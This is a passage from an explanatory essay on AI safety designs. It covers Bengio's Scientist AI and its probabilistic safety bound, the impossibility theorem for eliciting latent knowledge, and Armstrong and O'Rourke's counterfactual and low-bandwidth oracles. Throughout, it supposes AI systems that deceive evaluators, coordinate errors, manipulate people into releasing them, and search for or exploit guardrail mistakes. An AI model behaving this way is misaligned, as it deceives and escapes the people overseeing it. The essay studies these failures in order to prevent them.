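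Scientist AI addresses the first source of deception by recording statements in its training data as things somebody said, which gives the system no reason to say them too. It addresses the second by restricting training.

### Training that ignores consequences

Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose two versions of the Predictor, A and B, fit the training data equally well, and the developers try both at a water company. A exaggerates the risk of leaks. The company responds by installing more sensors, and the better readings make A's later forecasts more accurate than B's. If the developers keep A for that reason, they have selected it for the effects of its forecasts. Consequence-invariant training allows them to compare the two versions only on the fixed training data.

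The Predictor can still learn about consequences. During training, the developers may ask it what the company would do after an alarming forecast, and penalise it if its answer differs from the posterior. They may also add what happened at the company to the data for a later training run, labelled like any other observation. But they may not use those events to choose which Predictor to keep. A business that kept whichever version its customers liked best would bring back the incentive to please people.

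Bengio and colleagues also state the restriction mathematically, using symmetry. For example, a marker moves one step left or right each turn, and the Predictor announces the probability of a step to the right. Any announcement between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability, so the Predictor can influence where the marker goes. Left and right are otherwise equivalent. A consequence-invariant Predictor must then treat mirror-image positions symmetrically, so if it announces 60% at position 3, it must announce 40% at position −3. To steer the marker towards position 5 from both places, it would have to announce more than 50% at each, which the symmetry forbids. But it could steer the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

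The condition therefore rules out preferences only between outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent. Its protection against a real disaster depends on how many such symmetries connect the disaster to other outcomes, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They also acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to test the condition from a system's behaviour.

They prove that the exact posterior meets the condition. A real Predictor will have errors, which might happen to favour some outcome even if nothing in training rewarded this. The rest of their case is an argument that such an accident is extremely unlikely to be dangerous.

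### Why a harmful plan needs many errors

Bengio and colleagues set aside accidental harm from a single wrong answer and focus on harms the system could cause only through sustained effort, such as escaping human oversight or gathering power. Because a guardrail checks each answer, the Predictor could cause these harms only by underestimating the danger repeatedly, with errors that all advance the same plan.

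Bengio compares this with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough against a decent opponent, and a game takes about 100 moves, then a player who moves at random has a chance of

0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰

of playing a winning game. Somebody who wins regularly must be aiming at it.

*Safety from Honesty* gives a similar example, in which the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 false safety judgements in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

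The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, which Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't assume. A network might make all 10,000 judgements using one internal estimate of how vulnerable people are. If that estimate is too low in one network in 1,000, about one network in 1,000 makes all the errors together.

The appendix has a more careful calculation. Suppose a Predictor answers a million possible queries, 10,000 of which matter to some harmful plan, and its errors point in a random direction in this million-dimensional space. On average, 1% of its total squared error will fall on the 10,000 queries. If the plan needs 2%, the share of Predictors that reach this level is at most

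exp(−500,000 × 0.00391) ≈ 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

(The 0.00391 measures how far a share of 2% is from a share of 1%.) This no longer treats the 10,000 errors as separate coin tosses, but it still assumes that no direction is more likely than another. Bengio and colleagues warn that the result could fail if the errors that matter lie along directions in which a network can vary a lot with little effect on its training score. The vulnerable-people estimate would be an example.

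### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The training score, or loss, measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues divide the losses into narrow bands, so that the Predictors in each band are about equally accurate overall. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that always abstains. They measure this increase under the posterior, not the unknown truth.

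Two quantities then limit the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks still have random settings.
- **C_bad** is the most by which training multiplies that share within any band.

The theorem states that at every step of training

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. But if training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

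The proof takes a few lines. Suppose there are two bands, with dangerous shares of one in a billion and one in ten billion. After training, the shares are at most one in a million and one in ten million. Training may move Predictors between the bands, but the overall share is a weighted average of the two, so it can't exceed one in a million.

Some finite value of C_bad will nearly always exist, because a share of one in a billion can grow at most a billionfold. So the theorem is useful only if somebody can show that C_bad is small. Training selects strongly for low loss, which is why it reliably finds networks that can translate French even though hardly any random network can. But the bound compares Predictors whose losses are about the same, so this selection doesn't show that C_bad is large. C_bad depends on whether training has some accidental tendency to find the dangerous Predictors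 among equally accurate ones.

Researchers have long worried about inner optimisers, parts of a trained network that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. A single inner optimiser could coordinate thousands of errors. Bengio and colleagues answer that the resulting pattern of errors would still be rare and that nothing in training favours it. That is reasonable if goal-seeking doesn't help a network to predict. But if an inner optimiser were an easy way to predict well, training could favour one for that reason alone, and C_bad could be very large.

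### What is proved and what is assumed

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, describes the central result as an argument that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. It adds that this is "not an absolute guarantee" and rests on assumptions. They are substantial:

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior has no preference between equivalent futures | proved |
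| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | proved, given a finite C_bad |
| Only the posterior minimises the training objective | a requirement that the design must meet |
| R_shell is tiny | argued from geometry, but not established for any particular harm |
| C_bad is small | argued from the absence of any reward for consequences |
| A guardrail that used the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment | assumed |

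The assumption in the last row is easy to overlook. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, but small risks can accumulate. Suppose each released answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, a hundredth of the guardrail's threshold in an earlier example, and these increases add up. After 1,000 answers, the log-odds have risen by 10, which raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 96%. Designers would need to set a limit on the total increase.

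A simpler result holds even if C_bad is not small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the complete system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. But developers will release every real Predictor before it gets that close, and the result does not cover that case.

The case doesn't cover AI agents built on top of the Predictor or groups of Predictors that interact. It also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer people towards harm. It doesn't establish that the posterior would reflect a danger, since the data may contain too little information about it.

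### Eliciting latent knowledge

A more basic objection is that an AI's answers may not report what it has worked out. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK: how to train a capable AI so that it honestly reports what it knows, including about things its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a broad family of training methods can't be certain of solving it. (Ward also worked on *Safety from Honesty*, so this is not a dispute between two separate camps.)

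On one definition, an AI's answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model of the world. An honest answer can therefore be wrong, as when a football referee trusts a mistaken linesman. But there is a proof that if an AI is capable enough, and its information is sufficient to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a sensible way to get honest ones.

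The main example is an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, and the developers see only these reports. They can check an answer about the temperature directly, but they have to guess whether the sun was shining.

Suppose the developers call a day sunny if it was dry and warmer than 15 °C at noon, and this rule happens to be right on all 1,000 days used in training. An AI can then get a perfect score by working out either what the sky was like or what the developers would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that does the latter an evaluation simulator. After training, a report arrives for a dry day on which the temperature was 20 °C at dawn and only 21 °C at noon. Both kinds of AI can infer that thick cloud kept the sun from warming the air.

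| | Sky | Developers' verdict | Honest AI | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training days | varies | always right | 1,000 points | 1,000 points |
| New day | cloudy | "sunny" | "cloudy" | "sunny" |

The simulator has the information to give the right answer, but it reports the developers' mistake instead. Neither AI's behavior during training could have revealed the difference between them.

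The honest AI can score lower than the simulator if the developers also make mistakes during training. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 training days were warm, dry and cloudy, and the developers marked "sunny" as correct each time. The honest AI now scores 980 and the simulator still scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an AI can learn to predict such mistakes, every AI that earns the best possible score is dishonest.

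The impossibility theorem covers perfect feedback. Suppose the developers never make a mistake in training but would make one somewhere else, and the training method is indifferent between all AIs that do as well as possible in training. The method may then produce the simulator. The proof generalizes the weather example. The goals "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator would say" earn the same reward throughout training but lead to different answers later.

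The theorem doesn't give the probability that the method produces a simulator, so it would hold whether this happened every time or once in a trillion runs. Real training methods also have tendencies that don't appear in the reward, such as a bias towards solutions that are easy for a network to learn. These could favour honesty or simulation, and the theorem doesn't show which.

### How far the two results conflict

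Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, including Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues don't discuss the theorem, but they do address ELK. They concede that they haven't fully solved it, but argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require a full solution. Scientist AI must state its explanations in words and give each one a probability, and training penalises explanations that don't support the answer. Beliefs that the network can't put into words might stay hidden. But they argue that a hidden goal could do serious harm only if it showed up in the explanations or caused a coordinated pattern of errors, and that the bound covers such patterns.

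The two results are formally compatible, since one group proves that a bad outcome is possible and the other argues that one is improbable. If LawZero's training objective works as required, the theorem may not apply to it. Only the posterior minimises that objective. An evaluation simulator gives different answers from the posterior on days like the cloudy one, so it would have a higher loss and training would favour the posterior.

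Such an objective is hard to build. Developers can't calculate the posterior to check the Predictor against it, and they may not be able to tell from their records whether "the sun was shining" means that it was or only that people would say so. If both readings fit every record, their relative probability depends only on the prior.

LawZero's prior favours theories with short descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's weight, a 20-bit difference between a factual reading and its rival favours the shorter one by about a million to one. Bengio and colleagues expect factual readings to be shorter because one fact can explain many reports. But Scientist AI also needs a good model of what people would say, because most of its data record what people said. Once it has that model, answering as a person would might take very few extra bits. Nobody has measured which reading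 is shorter, and LawZero's reply to ELK depends on the answer.

An evaluation simulator could also undermine the bound, even without a goal of its own. If someone proposed a series of harmful steps that all looked safe to people, the simulator would underestimate the risk of every one. Because these errors would share a single simple cause, calculations that put the chance of such a pattern at one in 10⁸⁵⁰ would be badly wrong. The two results don't contradict each other, but Friedl and colleagues have identified the kind of failure that LawZero most needs to rule out.

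The same ambiguity can arise for Scientist AI, even though it gives probabilities and the AI that Friedl and colleagues consider gives its single best guess. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but somebody has to know the outcome to apply it. If the developers score forecasts of sunshine against their own verdicts, an AI can do well by giving the probability that they will say "sunny" instead of the probability that it will be sunny.

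### Other doubts about Scientist AI's honesty

When an audience member asked Bengio after his 2025 talk which part of his plan was most likely to prove difficult, he chose the problem of meaning. He has arguments that the unobserved statements will keep their ordinary meanings, but he said he couldn't completely rule out that they would drift. He suggested testing whether Scientist AI interprets them in the same way as a normal language model. This would detect a system that had given a statement an idiosyncratic meaning. It might not detect an evaluation simulator, because a normal language model has also learned what people would say.

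Another questioner asked about sabotage by an attacker who knows how LawZero labels its data and tries to plant false statements in it. Bengio answered that contextualisation would record a planted statement only as somebody's claim. This is a good defence against ordinary propaganda, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out an attack on the program that assigns the labels. If that program marked a false measurement as fact, the Predictor could honestly repeat the falsehood.

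Wiblin recalled in his interview that critics have also said it would be too easy to turn an oracle into an agent. A program could ask the Predictor which of several actions was most likely to achieve a goal, and then take that action. Bengio agrees and now plans to build agents this way, while preserving the Predictor's honesty. He sees the main danger in training a clever agent separately from its guardrail, because the agent could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He proposes that the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This helps if the Predictor can recognise the proposals it misjudges, but an agent searching for weaknesses would look for mistakes that the Predictor makes with confidence.

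### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could test the bound on small Predictors in simulated worlds where they know the exact posterior. They would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for Predictors whose errors combine to allow a specified harm. Bengio and colleagues propose much the same test, and accept that finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would refute the claim that such Predictors are rare.

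Finding no dangerous Predictors would be weaker evidence, because ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million training runs without one. Measuring R_shell directly is even harder. Random networks almost never have as low a loss as trained ones, so researchers would need special sampling methods to find untrained networks in the relevant loss bands.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to look for a large C_bad. Researchers would compare Predictors with the same loss and check whether anything that affects training, such as the slope or curvature of the loss, predicts which ones are dangerous. If it does, training could be accidentally steering towards the dangerous Predictors.

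An experiment could show that the impossibility theorem matters little in practice, though it couldn't refute the theorem. Researchers could build the weather reporter with a hidden record of the sunshine. They would train one group of models with ordinary feedback and another by LawZero's method, using only days when the feedback was right, and then test both groups on warm, cloudy days. If ordinary training nearly always produced honest models, the simulator would be possible but rare. If ordinary training produced simulators and LawZero's method didn't, that would be the best evidence so far that the method favours facts over what people would say. If both groups answered "sunny", LawZero would have to give up its claim that factual meanings win by default, at least for models of that size.

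The test days would have to include days when people are wrong about danger, as well as days when they are wrong about the weather. A Predictor might describe the sky correctly and still wrongly judge a chemical safe because every document it had read said so. Researchers could check for this error with invented chemicals in a simulated laboratory, where the measurements show a hazard that all the simulated experts have missed.

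## Whether correct answers are safe to act on

People can come to harm by acting on an oracle's answers even if those experiments go well and the oracle reports only what its proofs or evidence support. One reason is that they don't see the answers it leaves out.

### Choosing which truths to tell

Take the water main that had a 75% chance of being intact. Inspectors report "intact" for 90% of intact pipes and 30% of corroded ones. Twelve inspectors have now examined it independently, and four of them reported "intact" while eight reported "corroded". The oracle passes on only the four favourable reports. Each of these multiplies the odds that the pipe is intact by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so an engineer who reads them puts the odds at

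3 × 3⁴ = 243 to 1.

Each of the other eight reports would have divided the odds by 7. Based on all twelve, the odds that the pipe is intact are about 1 to 24,000. The oracle's output contains nothing false, but the engineer raises the pressure in a pipe that is almost certainly corroded.

The engineer could have avoided this by asking for every report, but that defence requires people to know what to ask for. It fails if the AI itself proposes the theorems or designs, which is why Bob objected when Alice suggested allowing this. If the AI outlined a framework for building another AI and proved something about it, he would worry that the framework hid a flaw in how the new AI made decisions.

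One flaw he mentions is Pascal's mugging. Suppose an AI always chooses the action with the greatest expected benefit, and a stranger promises to save 10¹⁵ lives in return for control of a power station. If the AI gives the promise a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of being true, the expected benefit is 100,000 lives, so it hands over the power station. A correct proof that this AI always maximises expected benefit would also prove that it has this flaw.

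Forbidding suggestions removes this danger at a high price, since thinking up theorems is most of the work in Bob's field.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A single answer to a single question can also do harm if enough people believe it. Suppose depositors ask a trusted oracle how likely their bank is to fail this week, and the oracle publishes its forecast:

| Published forecast | What depositors do | Actual chance of failure |
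|---|---|---|
| none | a few withdraw their money | 8% |
| below 20% | nearly all leave it in | 5% |
| 20% or more | they rush to withdraw it | 95% |

A forecast of 10% would be wrong, because the chance of failure would then be 5%. A forecast of 50% would be wrong too, because it would start a run on the bank. Only forecasts of 5% and 95% would still be right after people read them.

Accuracy doesn't favour either forecast, even though the 95% forecast ruins the bank and the 5% forecast helps to save it. If the oracle published 95% for a thousand such banks, about 950 would fail, and if it published 5%, about 50 would. It would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, with the same average squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

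Rewarding an oracle for accuracy can even favour a forecast that causes the failure it predicts. If a bank run made failure 99% certain, a forecast of 99% would have an average squared error of only 0.0099. An oracle rewarded more for smaller errors would then do best by issuing the forecast that starts the run.

Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a political example. If people vote for whichever candidate a highly respected AI predicts will win, the AI can predict a win for either candidate and be right.

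### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke look for designs that give even an extremely intelligent oracle no incentive to manipulate people. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle acts only to maximize its reward, at least one message would persuade people to release it, and being released would bring the highest possible reward. Without such a design, the oracle would send that message.

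Switching the oracle off before anyone read its answer would remove the incentive to manipulate, but also the incentive to be right. The "counterfactual oracle" restores the second incentive. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer against the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The rule is

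reward = *I* × *S*,

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for an honest forecast.

Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time and the score is 1 minus the squared error. When nobody reads a forecast, the bank has an 8% chance of failing, so the expected rewards are:

- for a forecast of 8%: 0.01 × 0.926 = 0.0093
- for a forecast of 95%: 0.01 × 0.170 = 0.0017

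The 95% forecast would start a run only if people read it, and the oracle gets zero reward if they do, whatever happens next. For the same reason, the oracle would get no reward for using a message to persuade people to release it. It therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

This works only if the oracle can't tamper with the scoring machine and nobody puts the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If someone did ask a second oracle, the first would be forecasting a world in which depositors had read the second one's answer, and published forecasts could again influence the result.

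The design allows answers of any length, and users can ask many questions at once. But a machine must be able to score every answer, which rules out many questions. If doctors ask whether a new treatment will work, they must test the treatment even when an erasure hides the forecast from them. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so at an erasure rate of 1%, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

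Its published answers can also be wrong, as Armstrong and O'Rourke found when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody saw its forecasts. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

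The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence people, but its answers still influence them. Suppose the bank gets into difficulty, and its chance of failing without a published forecast rises to 25%. The oracle reports 25%, the depositors panic, and the bank is then almost certain to fail.

### An oracle that chooses from a list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", the oracle picks from a list of answers that people have written and believe are safe. It cannot send a message that would persuade anyone to release it, because no such message is on the list.

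For example, investors might list *n* companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. If the company that the oracle picks comes *r*th, then

reward = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1).

With 101 companies, the oracle gets 1 for picking the best performer, 0.99 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

The oracle's reward must depend only on the current answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In a more extreme version of the problem that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, an oracle rewarded for all its future predictions could lie now to get more computing power, or to make the world easier to predict by getting people to kill one another.

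Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people are sure that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But if they can't check the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, they must check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask the second. The design therefore suits questions that people can break into small parts and check one at a time.

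Because people always read the answer, the oracle can still make its own prediction come true. If its recommendation would attract enough buyers to push any one of ten companies to the top, the oracle earns the full reward whichever of the ten it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies, which rules out the bank's depositors asking this oracle whether to expect a failure.

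On the other hand, the oracle can answer questions that no machine could score. Suppose a foundation wants to know which research project to support. It can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then base the oracle's reward on how much better its choice turned out. This judgement can be entirely subjective. However, the foundation has to pay for the second project, and people must think of every option themselves.

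Bob rejected even Alice's choice between two policies, because a hostile AI would name the one that helped a later AI take over. Armstrong and O'Rourke can answer that an oracle rewarded only for its current answer gains nothing from a later takeover. That holds only if training produces an oracle that pursues the reward, and Bob was assuming that the designers had failed to give the AI the goal they intended. The same objection applies to the counterfactual oracle, but not to a proof checker, which works whatever the prover's goals are.

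### How Scientist AI would handle its own influence

Bengio and colleagues propose that the Predictor account for the effects of publication by learning to answer questions such as "How likely is the bank to fail if the system publishes a forecast of 95%?" This treats the forecast as an intervention in the world rather than as evidence about it. In past records, high forecasts may have been correlated with weak banks. The Predictor has to ignore that correlation, because publishing a forecast can affect what depositors do next but not how much money the bank already had.

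Each of these questions has only one answer, so the Predictor has no choice to make. Ordinary computer code outside the Predictor then looks for forecasts that would still be right after publication, which means values of *q* that satisfy

*q* = P(failure, if the system publishes *q*).

For the bank, it finds 5% and 95%. Bengio and colleagues require the code to choose between them by explicit rules that people have audited. One permitted rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, which is 5% here. The guardrail would also block the 95% forecast, because publishing it raises the log-odds of failure by 5.4 compared with publishing no forecast, far more than the limit of 1 in the earlier example.

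Sometimes every possible forecast would be wrong once published. Suppose forecasting a 50% or higher chance of a jam in a tunnel keeps most drivers away and cuts the chance to 10%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 90%. The code can then publish the forecast with the smallest error, 50%, but that is still wrong by 40 percentage points, so it would probably be better to publish no forecast.

This approach sacrifices less usefulness than the other two. People don't have to discard any answers or write a list, and a published forecast takes its own effect into account. But the Predictor has to predict how people will react to its forecast, and there may be little evidence about how they would react to an AI with unprecedented authority. If a forecast of 4% were enough to make depositors panic, the forecast of 5% would start the run it was meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating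 small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, but these might not reveal much about a national panic.

Auditing also doesn't make the choice neutral. Nearly everyone would want the bank to survive, but people disagree about who should win an election. If either election forecast would be correct and the code chose between them, whoever wrote its rules could decide the election. The system should withhold the forecast in that case.

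### Questions from people who mean harm

None of these designs stops someone from using a true answer to hurt people. A proof that a power station's software has a security hole is as useful to an attacker as to the engineers who would repair it.

Scientist AI's guardrail offers some protection. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if a user asked how to build a bomb, the system would estimate a high probability of harm and refuse. He added that society has to decide how much risk to accept for each kind of harm. A strict limit would stop more attackers but also turn away many honest users. For example, if 1 in 10,000 people who ask at what pressure a valve bursts wants to cause an explosion, refusing everyone denies the answer to 9,999 people who may need it to prevent an explosion.

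An attacker could also split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The guardrail can consider a user's earlier questions if the surrounding code supplies them, but this won't help if the attacker asks each part from a different account. The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover deliberate misuse or questions designed to fool the Predictor.

The system's owners may be more dangerous than its users, since they can remove the guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship than people are to lose control of AI by accident. He thinks this partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent loss of control. To prevent dictatorship, he wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate one another, and to share its benefits.

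### Turning the oracle into an agent

Bengio claimed in his 80,000 Hours interview that an agent built on the Predictor could have the same kind of safety guarantee as the Predictor. He said the agent would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a neural network with random settings could achieve only by incredible luck.

An agent trained separately from the guardrail that checks its actions could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio would therefore use one network to estimate both how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. The developers would control the training of both abilities, so they could avoid pushing the agent towards actions for which the guardrail's harm estimate is uncertain. To achieve something harmful, the network would have to depart far from the Bayesian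 posterior, and training penalises such departures.

Bengio hasn't yet published a proof of this. The later paper by Bengio and colleagues covers only the Predictor and lists safety cases for agents built on it as future work.

The most serious difficulty is that an agent searches. The case for the Predictor's safety relies on training that never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, so its errors have no reason to add up to a harmful plan. But an agent chooses actions for their consequences, and its search can pick out the errors that matter. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the guardrail independently approves each dangerous plan with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the agent picked an approved plan at random, the chance of a dangerous one would be about 1 in 9,000. But suppose the dangerous plans are also the most effective, because they cut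 corners. The agent will then choose a dangerous plan whenever the guardrail has approved at least one, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Bengio's proposal that the network reject questions it can't answer reliably would help. If it caught nine in ten of these mistakes, the probability would fall to about 10%, but searching through ten times as many plans would raise it back to 63%. Training both abilities together might do better if it made the agent avoid such plans altogether, but nobody has shown that it would.

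Abstaining is also harder for an agent because it needs a safe default action, as Bengio and colleagues note. A system landing an aircraft, for example, can't safely stop halfway through.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, asked whether an AI built this way would be less capable than its rivals, citing a longstanding worry that oracles learn less because they can't run experiments. Bengio answered that an agent built on the Predictor could choose the experiments that would teach it most, subject to the guardrail. Wiblin also pointed out that earlier AI models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. He expects better reasoning to make it more capable than current models, but LawZero has not yet tested this at scale.

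Bengio also expects that a competitive agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford, and might take years to develop. Meanwhile, he would use the Predictor as a guardrail for existing agents. Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio broadly agreed, though he thinks a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm. This would be cheaper, but an agent cleverer than the guardrail might find its mistakes.

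Using the system only as an oracle doesn't entirely avoid the problem with searching. If people ask the oracle about thousands of plans and carry out the one that looks best, they are doing the same search an agent would do, and they will also tend to pick plans that the oracle has evaluated incorrectly.
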